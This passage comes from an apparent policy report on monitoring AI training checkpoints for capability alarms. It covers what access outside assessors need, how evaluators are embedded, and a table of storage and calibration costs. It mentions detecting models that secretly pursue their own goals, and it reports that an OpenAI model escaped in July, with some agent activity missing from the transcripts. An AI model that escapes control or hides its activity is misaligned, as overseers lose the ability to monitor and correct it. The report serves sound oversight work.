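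An assessor who can only send prompts to a model can't run an alarm like Howe's. Charnock and colleagues call prompt-only access "black-box", even when it includes checkpoints from the middle of training. Reading attention patterns requires at least grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's internal state. Computing Howe's copying score also requires at least grey-box access, because the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to each token.

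Apollo Research suggests that developers could begin without handing over that access, by running an assessor's fixed set of tests on their own checkpoints and returning the results. Assessors learn more if they can query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on anything odd. Both kinds of testing can happen during training, so neither has to delay a release. Apollo Research mainly wants to detect models that secretly pursue their own goals, but a capability alarm needs the same checkpoints.

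To verify a forecast, assessors would need the checkpoints, a time-stamped copy of the frozen rule, the full log of measurements and the results from the blocked runs. They would also need to know when the training recipe changed. Apollo Research's proposed process reviews would have the developer document each intervention and what prompted it. When two neighbouring checkpoints differ sharply, the developer could share only the training data used between them, which would limit the commercial risk and might show what caused the change.

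Evaluators would need more than one visit, since an alarm can go off at any time and lasts only days. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators continuous access comparable to an employee's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Reviews that begin after an incident are more limited. After OpenAI's model escaped in July, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10 percent of its agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

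### What it would cost

Published figures for small runs give a rough idea of the resources needed for calibration. Howe's 118 language models needed only one consumer graphics card. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens took 32 H100 chips six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that using 25 seeds for rigorous comparisons would cost about 10 million dollars, which its developers considered ruinous.

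The estimates below assume a frontier model that uses 200 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 15 million chip-hours at the efficiency of the 1.7-billion-parameter run. The estimates also assume prices of $2.50 per chip-hour and $20 a month per terabyte of storage.

| Item | Quantity | Cost in dollars | Share of the run's computation |
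|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights only | 355 checkpoints of 2 terabytes | 14,000 a month | none |
| Storing everything needed to resume training | 355 checkpoints of 14 terabytes | 100,000 a month | none |
| Measurements for 20 monitors | 10 million tokens per monitor at each checkpoint | 60,000 | 0.2% |
| Calibration for one capability | 30 normal and 59 blocked runs | 1.1 million | 3% |
| Calibration for 20 capabilities | 30 normal and 1,180 blocked runs | 15 million | 41% |

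The last row assumes separate blocked runs for each capability. A developer could save a lot by blocking several capabilities in the same run, if removing the data for one didn't affect the others. Costs would rise steeply if models of this size were too small to acquire the skill. Storing checkpoints is cheap, but each one is another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

Evaluations after an alarm can cost more than the measurements that triggered the alarm. The review at OpenAI used about $400,000 of AI analysis to go through the agents' records.

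Needlessly stopping the assumed run for a day would also waste about 163,000 chip-hours, roughly what 33 of the small runs use. Calibration for one capability would save at least as much compute as it uses if it prevented three days of mistaken halts. These figures exclude the search for the precursor, and nobody knows how long that would take for a dangerous capability.
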